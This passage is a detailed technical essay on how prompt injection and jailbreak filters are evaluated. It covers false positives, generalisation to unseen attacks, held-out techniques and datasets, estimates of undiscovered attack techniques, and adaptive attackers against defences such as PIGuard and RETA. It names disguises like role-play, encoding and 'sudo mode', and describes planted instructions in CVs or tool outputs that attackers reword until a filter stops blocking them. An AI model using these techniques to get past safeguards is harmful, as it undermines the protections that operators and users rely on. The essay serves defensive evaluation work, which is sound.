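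The NotInject result may be too favourable, because Li and Liu used the same language model and instructions to write both the new training texts and the test. Liu later tested PIGuard, a filter that gave identical scores to InjecGuard on every input, and found that it wrongly flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs. One of these, a short message confirming a password change, got the maximum score.

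Shire and Kim found the same weakness more directly. They added 419 harmless prompts containing security vocabulary to the training data. These were written in the same style as their own 600 test prompts but did not overlap with them. The most accurate filter's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on test prompts from public collections. The filter had overfitted to one kind of harmless prompt, much as a filter can overfit to known attacks.

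Increasing the number of these examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. But 419 is a small addition to about 27,000 training examples, and Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections. A larger and more varied set might have worked better.

Training on inputs like those the filter will receive may also help. Liu found that a filter from Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs, wrongly flagged none of the harmless tool outputs in one benchmark and 0.7% in another. But Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% in both without such training, so the training data can't be the only explanation for low error rates.

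Pairs are also limited because developers will choose them to match the attacks they know about. If the bakery has never seen an attack that asks the chatbot to correct a recipe card, nobody will think to add a harmless request for a correction. Once the bakery finds that attack and adds variations of it to the corpus, the filter may start blocking customers who want help with their own recipes, until someone adds harmless examples of these requests too. Pairs may also help against unseen attacks if they lead the filter to recognise the payload under any disguise, but the reduction in false positives doesn't show that this has happened.

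### When the same words come from different users

Pairs can't help if the harmless request and the harmful one are identical. Suppose the bakery's owner and a competitor both type "List what we pay each supplier". The filter computes *f*(*x*) from the text alone, so both requests get the same score. It will block both or neither, whatever the threshold and however much more it is trained on the same text. If the training data contains the text with both labels, the filter can at most learn how often the text is harmful. If 5 of every 1,000 people who send it are competitors, blocking it turns away 995 legitimate users, and allowing it lets 5 attackers through.

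The filters that Shire and Kim tested all have this limitation, since they receive a single text and keep no record of earlier requests. To distinguish the owner from the competitor, the bakery needs information outside the text, such as which account the user has logged in to. It can't rely on users saying that they own the bakery, because a competitor can type that too. Giving the chatbot access to the prices only when the owner has logged in would be safer still.

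Prompt injection filters often lack information about who wrote each part of the input. "Recommend this candidate for interview" is an ordinary instruction if the recruiter types it, but an attack if a candidate hides it in a CV. Some of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' test set add another task to the end of a document, with no suspicious wording. A user might add a second question in the same way, which may be why the model trained with StruQ refused so many second questions from users.

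Extra information helps only if the filter can interpret it. When Liu gave the Sheltron filter the user's goal along with each tool output, its false positive rate rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on one benchmark and from 4.4% to 69.7% on another. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for it. Liu also had two general-purpose language models judge the tool outputs after seeing the user's request. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks, while the Horizon-Labs filter, which didn't see the request, caught 82% on one benchmark and all of them on the other.

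Sometimes the developer has no information that distinguishes harmless users from malicious ones. Two people with the same kind of account and no earlier messages might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, one to keep a child safe and the other to hurt someone. The developer then has to decide whether the answer is dangerous enough to withhold from both.

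## Measuring whether a filter has overfitted to known attacks

A filter has overfitted when it detects the kinds of attack its developer collected much better than it detects other kinds. The generalisation gap measures this as the difference between two detection rates:

G = D(known) − D(unseen)

Both rates have to come from the same filter at the same threshold. If the bakery's filter catches 97% of new grandmother plays but only 62% of requests to correct a recipe card, a technique missing from its corpus, the gap is 35 percentage points.

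The gap between a filter's detection rates on known and unseen attacks means little without both rates and the false positive rate, because a bad filter can have a small gap. A filter that catches 30% of known attacks and 29% of unseen ones has a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that blocks every input has no gap. The gap also depends on how different the unseen attacks are from the training data.

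### Four tests of increasing difficulty

Suppose the filter's training data consists of plays in which a grandmother dictates the lemon cake recipe, all from the bakery's own staff. A developer could test the filter in four ways:

| Test | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The same play with an uncle, or in Spanish | The filter does more than match its training texts |
| New payload | A play in which she dictates the supplier prices | It can detect the technique without the familiar request |
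| Held-out technique | A request to correct a recipe card, with nothing similar in training | It detects something the two techniques have in common |
| Held-out source | Attacks from a forum that supplied no training data | It doesn't depend on the style, format or topics of its old sources |

The order is only rough. If the forum's attacks are mostly grandmother role-plays, a filter can pass the last test without having to catch a new technique. An unfamiliar technique may also be easy to catch if it doesn't disguise the payload. The hardest test changes both the technique and the source. The altered attacks in RapidResponseBench fall between new wording and a held-out technique.

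If a test changes both the harmful request and its disguise, a failure could be due to either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) separates the two. It applies 12 disguises to 808 harmful requests, using half of the requests for training and half for testing. Some disguises wrap fixed text around the request and others rewrite it, but only wrapped requests go into training. The test half therefore contains new requests in both familiar and unfamiliar disguises, and the difference between the two results is due to the disguise. The same design would suit testing an input filter.

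### How variations leak into the test set

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 variations of each of six attacks, trains a filter on a random 80% of the 6,000 texts and tests it on the other 1,200. Each test text then has about 800 near-copies in the training set. The filter could score almost perfectly by recognising them, so the test measures at most whether it can catch new wordings of the same six attacks.

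To test for held-out techniques, the developer has to keep all the variations of an attack together, train on five of the six groups, test on the sixth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. But there are still only six techniques. Variations of the same attack tend to get caught or missed together, and the more they do, the less each one adds. If there are *n* variations in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the number of independent tests is roughly

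n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If all the variations of an attack always get the same result, ρ is 1 and the 6,000 variations provide only as much information as six independent tests. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as about 12. Catching all six held-out techniques would still be fairly weak evidence, because a filter that catches only 61% of all techniques would catch six out of six about 5% of the time. Finding six more techniques would help much more than generating another 1,000 variations of each attack, which would add very little.

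Payloads can leak in the same way. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a model's answer was harmful, using answers from 16 models to the same questions. Each question could appear 16 times, and again with each attack technique, so after a random split a classifier could do well by learning which questions usually draw harmful answers. The paper therefore kept all rows with the same question on the same side of the split. This split properly tests the classifiers on new payloads, but the same techniques can still appear on both sides.

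Shire and Kim also kept prompts from the same seed together. One of their filters had an F1 score above 98 out of 100 on the held-out part of their ordinary data, but it blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Changes in subject matter also caused errors. A filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model, caught nearly all attacks in other domains but only 43.5% of attacks involving computer code. Their simple word-based filter caught attacks in legal text as reliably as before, but wrongly blocked 25.2% of harmless legal prompts. Measuring only missed attacks would not have revealed these false positives.

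### Ten public filters on new prompts

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a public filter was trained on, so they can't hold out an attack technique themselves. But they can write new prompts and compare the filter's results on them with its results on published prompts. Young (2025) did this with ten filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 145 new prompts alongside published collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations.

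Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores are misleading and that developers should judge filters mainly by how well they generalise.

These figures measure accuracy, the share of all prompts that a filter classified correctly, and the two sets had very different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of harmless ones. A filter that allows nearly everything would do much better on the public set even if it had not been trained on any of the prompts.

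The number of prompts is also unclear. Young gives a total of 1,445, but the listed sources add up to 1,545 because they include 610 harmless prompts, not the printed 510. The counts by category suggest that 100 harmless prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark were never used in the test. The published accuracy figures also fit a test of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which would leave 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public set.

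With those numbers, it's possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter caught. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If it allowed all ten harmless ones, it caught 39 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29%. If it blocked all ten, it caught 49, or 36%. It caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, about 767, so it must have caught between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for four other filters gives these ranges:

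| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

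Qwen3Guard's gap is still at least 53 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain it. But Llama Guard's 26-point gap almost disappears, because that filter caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set.

The smaller Granite filter's gap also nearly disappears, but this is a poor reason to prefer it. It caught about half the harmful prompts in each set and refused 25.7% of harmless ones, so its advantage over Qwen3Guard on the new prompts may come partly from blocking more prompts overall, whether harmful or harmless. In 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt instead of giving a verdict, so its accuracy doesn't only reflect how well it recognises attacks.

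The small number of new prompts is a less serious problem, because Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, far smaller than Qwen3Guard's loss. But that margin is valid only if the prompts are independent, and 75 of the 145 used one of two framings, academic research or corporate business. Across all the filters, 87.3% of the business-framed attacks got through.

A bigger problem is that the new prompts differed from the public ones in several ways at once. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas the new ones mostly sound like professional requests. Young acknowledges that the choice of new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's vendor database. An honest supplier could easily ask the same thing, and a filter's policy might allow it. The annotators agreed closely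 on which new prompts were harmful, but some filters' developers might have disagreed with them.

The study is good evidence that three filters with high scores on public prompts did much worse on harmful requests written in professional language. It is weak evidence that they had memorised the public prompts, and Young accepts that the results can't prove this. The study also gives little support for ranking filters by the gap between their two scores.

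### The same requests with and without a disguise

*AdaptiveGuard* avoided several of these problems by using the same 100 harmful requests throughout. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of the requests in plain English, 50% in a template, 20% in computer code and 12% in an encoded format.

The payloads and their correct labels were the same each time, so the disguises must have caused the losses of 22, 52 and 60 points. The sample is small, but losses this large are very unlikely to be chance. The test can't show how much of each loss was due to the technique being new to Llama Guard, because encoded text might be hard for a filter of this kind even after training.

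The proposed remedy is a much smaller filter that flags inputs far from its training data as possible new attacks. It then updates a small share of its weights on those inputs. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new attack.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by the same team, with more than 22,000 prompts and ten techniques. Llama Guard caught 57.65% of disguised attacks, 24 points below its rate for undisguised ones. After the team fine-tuned 0.05% of its weights, mainly to teach it about template attacks, it caught 91.67%. Decoding or translating inputs with a program first, without the fine-tuning, raised detection by 18.58 points. Much of the original loss therefore came from disguises that Llama Guard had not learned to handle, rather than from a basic inability to detect the attacks.

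### Holding out whole techniques

A developer who trains the filter can control exactly which techniques it learns from. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* left each of five types of jailbreak out of training in turn. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, caught 98.3% of attacks when every type was in the training data. It caught these shares of the types it had not trained on:

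| Held-out type | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming special access ("sudo mode") | 100% |
| Role-play | 96% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 92% |

The classifier may have appeared to overfit very little because three of the five attack types (the superior model, sudo mode and the simulated jailbreak) belong to the same family. When one of these was left out of training, the classifier could still learn from the other two. It did worst on ethical appeals, the type least like the others.

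The training data may also have contained some attacks of the type that was meant to be left out. The researchers labelled a small share of the jailbreaks by type and used classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% to label the rest, so a mislabelled attack could end up on the wrong side of the split. Nearly all the jailbreaks (1,405 of 1,483 before the researchers added reworded copies) came from a single collection, so the training and test attacks mostly shared a source.

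Other detectors have done much worse on distant techniques. The detector in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) was trained only on attacks from GCG, a method that automatically searches for character strings that make an attack work. It recognised attacks from another method in the same group but failed on a different type of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their regularly retrained detector on 2,800 prompts from two automated attack methods it had not trained on. A separate monitoring method caught four times as many, and they concluded that the detector could not generalise to new attacks. The 2,800 prompts combined just 56 attack strings with 50 payloads, so this too tests two methods rather than 2,800 independent attacks.

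*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reported a much more encouraging result for a defence that adjusts the protected model internally. When trained on only undisguised harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding machine-optimised attacks and human-written jailbreaks to the training data made little difference, changing the average to 96.58%. With or without those examples, the defence wrongly refused about 10% of prompts in a test of over-refusal. The result shows that a defence can work on techniques missing from its training data, though an input filter might not do as well because it doesn't have the same access to the protected model's processing.

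### Holding out whole datasets

Training on data from many sources doesn't guarantee a good test if the test data comes from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Its classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, so it needs access to a language model's internals, unlike filters that use only the text.

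Fomin tested it in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the combined data at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, which means the classifier misranked 4 pairs in 1,000 in the first test and 88 in the second. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Some of these drops may be due to how Fomin combined the results, because each held-out dataset had its own classifier and different classifiers' scores may not be on exactly the same scale.

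Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a more direct comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the same dataset in training | Accuracy with that dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest differences may mean little. Enron contains only harmless emails, so its 16.6-point loss means the classifier wrongly flagged many more of them when it had not trained on similar ones. A new source can therefore cause false positives as well as missed attacks.

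Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts are especially easy to classify in cross-validation. If every email from Enron is harmless, a classifier can get those emails right by recognising their format. Fomin still found a weighted gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts.

Surprisingly, training on one set of jailbreaks hardly helped the classifier detect jailbreaks from another. Accuracy on jailbreaks was 70.8% when one jailbreak dataset was left out of training and 69.8% when both were. Indirect prompt injections showed a similar pattern, with 62.3% accuracy when one dataset was left out and 61.6% when all three were. But accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out, probably because the two datasets were very similar.

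This may help explain why BERT did so well on held-out techniques. Its training and test attacks came mostly from one collection, and Fomin's results suggest that a familiar source can matter more than a familiar category of attack. But the two studies used different classifiers and data, so the comparison is only suggestive. A stricter test would hold out a technique and a source together.

The choice of test can also change which filter looks best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found that fine-tuned language models did best on ordinary test data and on its main set from outside sources, but a simpler word-based filter remained competitive on a benchmark with difficult harmless prompts. A developer who chooses a filter by its score on a random-split test may therefore choose the wrong one for real traffic.

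### Telling the explanations apart

A large gap can have at least four causes: the filter memorised the public test data, it learned surface markers, the new attacks are harder, or the new data was labelled using a different definition of an attack. These causes need different remedies, so a developer needs to know which one produced the gap.

To check for memorised test data, a developer can reword the public attacks without changing their technique or payload. If detection falls sharply, the filter probably relied on their exact wording. Young's real-world jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so newer filters could easily have trained on them, but the study didn't include a reworded set. It tried seven versions of the instructions given to the filters, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. A badly chosen instruction is therefore unlikely to have caused its gap, but this result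 doesn't show whether it had memorised the prompts.

A filter is less likely to be relying on memorised attacks when it is tested on a dataset left out of training. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in other datasets, but none of these were attacks. The classifier could have relied on surface markers instead. A similar classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, so the prompts contained the information needed for this shortcut.

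To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. If a feature's weight in the classifier falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is removed from training, the feature keeps 12.5% of its weight and was probably a marker for that dataset. Fourteen of the 50 most heavily weighted features kept less than half their weight. Yet deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. Seven standard methods for reducing such shortcuts didn't close the gap either. Surface markers therefore probably contribute to the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

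A controlled change to a prompt gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues inserted either a word common in attacks or a neutral technical word of similar length into harmless prompts. The attack words increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while the neutral words had no such effect. Since the prompts were otherwise the same, the attack words must have caused the extra refusals.

To find out whether the new attacks are simply harder, a developer can add examples of them to the training data and test the filter again on fresh ones. If D⁺(unseen) is the detection rate after this extra training, the gap splits into two parts:

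G = [D(known) − D⁺(unseen)] + [D⁺(unseen) − D(unseen)]

The part of the gap that remains after training is roughly due to difficulty, and the part that training closes is roughly due to unfamiliarity. Suppose the bakery's filter catches 95% of plays and 60% of recipe corrections. After training on some recipe corrections, it catches 80% of new ones. Of the original 35-point gap, about 15 points are due to difficulty and 20 to unfamiliarity. If the new examples are near-copies of the ones added to training, the attacks will look easier than they are.

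Fomin's datasets differ in the same way. The classifier got only 80.2% of Deepset prompts right even after training on other Deepset prompts, so Deepset was hard but not especially unfamiliar. Jayavibhav was easy but unfamiliar, since the classifier got 94.5% right with training on that dataset and 69.1% without. Difficulty also depends on the filter. A classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of attacks from InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, without training on any of them, while one based on a small Qwen model caught none.

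Finally, the filter and the test may define an attack differently. Fomin found that PromptGuard 2 caught only 36.7% of plain harmful requests and ProtectAI v2 caught none, while Llama Guard caught 97.4% of them but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. These differences don't necessarily mean that any of the filters had overfitted. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's own jailbreak test for PromptGuard covers only jailbreak techniques, not harmful content, so PromptGuard isn't meant to catch an undisguised request for something dangerous. Before calculating a gap, a developer should relabel the new prompts under the filter's own policy and remove any it wasn't meant to block.

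## Why success against known attacks does not guarantee success against unseen ones

Even a filter with no measurable generalisation gap has only faced attacks that somebody had already found. The argument that it may still fail on new ones has three premises:

1. A corpus contains the attacks that particular people and programs happened to find, and other searchers would have found different ones.
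2. Attackers can choose their attacks after the developer has drawn the boundary.
3. No filter that lets harmless requests through can also block every attack.

Each premise has a reply that limits how much follows from it.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Suppose the bakery's red team has found 1,000 successful attacks and sorted them by technique. Most techniques have many examples, but 18 have only one. The Good–Turing estimate uses these single examples to predict how often the next find will use a technique that isn't in the corpus yet:

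f₁ / n = 18 / 1,000 = 1.8%

Here *n* is the number of attacks and f₁ is the number of techniques with exactly one example. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma machine.

To see why it works, we can remove one of the 1,000 attacks at random and treat it as newly found. Its technique is missing from the other 999 only if the attack is one of the 18 that are the sole examples of their techniques, which has a 1.8% chance.

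The estimate assumes that the attacks found are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Even if they are, chance could easily have made the count 14 or 22 instead of 18. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for such draws. The probability that the true share of unseen items exceeds its average by more than ε is at most exp(−*n*ε²), and the same limit applies to falling below the average by more than ε. For 1,000 attacks, this allows a deviation of about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence, more than three times the estimate. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 37,000 attacks. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but a developer can't count on that.

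Machine-generated variations make the estimate misleading. If the bakery adds 50 variations of every attack, every technique has more than one example and the estimate falls to zero, even though nobody has discovered anything new. The team should count only attacks found separately. The estimate also depends on how the team groups its attacks. If it treats the grandmother play and the uncle play as different techniques, more techniques will have only one example and the estimate will be higher.

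Software testers have used the method for years. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, which looks for faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. He treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He tested the estimates by running a fuzzer called AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found them reasonably accurate. This is encouraging for red teams because AFL, like many attack generators, bases new inputs on earlier ones, so its inputs aren't independent either. Böhme also describes a version for inputs that belong to several species at once. Red teams would need that version, since the attacks in WildTeaming's data combined more than six tactics on average.

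The estimate is useful even if testing has found no faults. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that an input that exposes the first fault would also be the first of its species, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a fault. But the bound applies only to inputs that the same fuzzer would generate.

Nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing estimate for red-team techniques. The nearest work is probably *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the idea to deployed machine-learning systems. It estimates how often a system will encounter situations for which it has too few examples or none. This approach would suit filters too, because two examples of a technique may cover it hardly better than none.

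### Comparing two red teams

With two red teams, a developer can estimate how many techniques exist in total. Suppose one team finds 40 techniques, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's techniques. If it found half of all techniques, then its 30 are half of 60. In general, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the teams found and *m* is the number they share. Between them the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same method, the Lincoln Index, for faults in software. Code reviewers find faults but leave them in place, and the developer checks how many of them a separate testing team finds again.

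This estimate works only if the two searches are independent. Suppose there are 60 techniques that either team might think of and another 1,000 that neither would. The expected overlap is still 20 and the estimate is still 60, just as if the other 1,000 techniques didn't exist.

Red teams often read the same papers and forums, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. When teams specialise, the estimate is too high. If one team concentrates on translation and the other on long conversations, they might share only 5 techniques, and the estimate would rise to 240.

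In WildTeaming, Jiang and colleagues found 2,526 clusters of tactics in one collection of conversations and 3,903 in another, with about 740 in both. The formula gives a rough total of 13,300, so the 5,688 distinct clusters they found would be fewer than half. That total may be too high if their clustering split some tactics in two, or too low because both collections came from ordinary chatbot users, who probably try similar things.

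The total can also change during the search. *Vulnerability Forecasting* notes that an estimate of the remaining faults may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. A developer who replaces the model behind a filter has a similar problem, since the new model may decode disguised attacks that the old one didn't.

### An attacker who searches differently

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the red team's next successful attack uses a technique missing from the corpus. Knowing that this chance is 1.8% puts no limit on the same chance for an outside attacker, which is 100% if the attacker relies on a technique that the red team would never try.

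A limit would require knowing how different the two searches can be. If the attacker uses no technique more than *c* times as often as the red team does, then

Q(U) ≤ c × P(U)

Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in 5% of their attack templates and 69% of a sample of contest entries, a ratio of nearly 14. If *c* were 14, an estimate of 1.8% for the red team would allow up to 25% for the attacker. But this ratio is for a technique that both groups used, and nobody can measure *c* for techniques that haven't been discovered.

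The best response is to search for attacks in more than one way. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses a separate Good–Turing estimate for each source of discoveries to choose which source to query next. A developer could likewise spend more on whichever red team is still finding the most new techniques, or hire people with different languages and professions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which risks a red team covers depends partly on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and its access to tools.

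The filter may also catch attacks that use new techniques. If 1.8% of attacks use new techniques and the filter catches 62% of those, only about 0.7% of attacks will be both new and missed. The results on held-out techniques suggest that this catch rate can range from very low to very high.

### What a clean test can prove

NVIDIA holds that passing a set of existing attack prompts can never indicate security, because the range of possible attacks is infinite. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that when a red team attacks a filter and finds nothing, the result can be good evidence, but only about fairly common failures.

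Kaur compares two hypotheses, one that a system fails at some rate *p* and the other that it fails at half that rate. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Suppose a developer considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, then runs 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests. If no test fails, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. Changing the odds tenfold would take 458 tests without a failure in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so a thousand variations of six attacks would provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

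The failure rate also depends on who is testing. Kaur therefore replaces it with two probabilities, the chance that a given search succeeds against an unsafe system and the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If a red team's search would break 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones, a single failed search multiplies the odds that the filter is weak by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If it would break 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice a developer would have to estimate the real probabilities by testing the red team on filters of known quality.

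Tests provide some evidence, so NVIDIA's position is too strong if it means that they provide none. But a search that finds no successful attack is evidence about that kind of search, and an attacker can use a different kind.

### When the attacker reacts to the filter

A fixed test averages over the attacks in it, whereas an adaptive attacker can look for the filter's weakest point. Suppose the bakery tests its filter on three techniques:

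| Technique | Share of test attacks | Share that the filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 80% | 1% |
| Translation | 18% | 3% |
| Recipe correction | 2% | 60% |

The filter misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.18 × 3% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.5% of the test attacks. An attacker who tries all three techniques and then keeps using the best one will get past the same filter 60% of the time, because that technique made up only 2% of the test attacks but now makes up all of the attacker's.

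Persistence helps an attacker too, even without a new technique. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* predicts the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in *N* attempts:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and α and β describe how much vulnerability varies between requests. If α is 0.2 and β is 3.8, 5% of single attempts succeed, but about half of requests succeed within 100 attempts and 68% within 1,000. If every request had the same 5% chance per attempt, more than 99% would succeed within 100 attempts, so treating all requests as equally vulnerable can greatly overstate the danger. A developer can use the formula to extrapolate from a small number of measured attempts to many more of the same kind of attack, but not to predict the discovery of new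 kinds.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark where an AI agent does tasks such as banking and travel booking while some of the data it retrieves contains planted instructions. The fixed attacks were ready-made templates. Programs generated the adaptive attacks by revising the planted text in response to the defended agent's behaviour until it worked or they ran out of attempts.

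With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0% on adaptive ones.

These two sets of results aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. They also chose those 40 from cases in which the undefended agent was vulnerable. A rate of 50.0% is also imprecise, because it means 20 cases out of 40.

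Their averages over all the attack methods allow a partial check on whether the choice of cases explains the increase:

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's actions with those in a masked second run | 3.9% | 20.8% |
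| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard reduced the success of fixed attacks by nine-tenths but gave no protection on average against adaptive ones. This probably isn't just because the adaptive cases were harder, since the undefended agent did about equally badly in both tests. The pattern was similar with Llama 3.1 8B, where PIGuard lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.5% to 2.5%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time with PIGuard and 14.2% without a defence.

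He and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to what the filters inspect. Each filter scores how closely a retrieved text resembles known injections, but the attacker writes that text. The attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change the features that raise the score until the filter no longer blocks the text.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The study aimed to find out whether the defences could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need.

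### Training on adaptive attacks

Adding adaptive attacks to the corpus does not necessarily protect a model against unseen ones. In one study, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, then trained the agent's model on the attacks it produced. Most of these attacks were close copies of two templates. The trained model resisted those, but attacks from one family that it had not trained on succeeded in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%. An adaptive search against the trained model succeeded in 40.0%.

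The paper's conclusion that the training failed to improve robustness against held-out strategies is too strong. Average attack success across all five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the adaptive search had succeeded 57.5% of the time before training. The training gave partial but very uneven protection. Attack success rose on one family by about 21 of 420 cases, and some of that increase may be due to chance.

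One remedy is to reward the attacker for using new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each successful attack, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a small set of recurring elements. A judge model then scores, from 1 to 5, how well the existing elements explain each new attack. The reward is higher when they explain it less well, so rewording an old attack brings little reward.

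To test this, they trained a series of models on attacks from successive phases of the search and measured each model against a held-out type of attack. Over the search, attack success rose from 20.0% to 25.0% without the diversity reward and fell from 50.0% to 20.0% with it. The fall was large mainly because that run started with such a high rate, and the two runs ended only 5 points apart, so this is weak evidence for covering more strategies.

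RETA combines these more varied attacks with a requirement that the model explain, before each action, how the action follows from the user's own task, which the attacker can't rewrite. Six adaptive attack methods, each tried on 40 cases, succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 7 of 240 attempts. The agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 61.9% without it. RETA trains the agent itself, so a separate input filter might not do as well, and the RETA paper's own tests gave the attacks a limited budget. Still, the result shows that some defences are harder for adaptive attackers to defeat than others.

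The tests also gave attackers advantages. He and colleagues assumed that attackers know all the technical details of the defence except secret credentials, and can see what the agent does. In practice, somebody who hides an instruction in a CV may never learn whether it worked. It still makes sense to test a defence against well-informed attackers, because details leak and people can practise on public filters at home. But the resulting success rate doesn't predict how often the average attacker would succeed.

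### Vassilev's proof

A finite filter can block an infinite number of attacks, since even a single regular expression can match infinitely many texts. The last premise therefore can't rest on the number of attacks alone.

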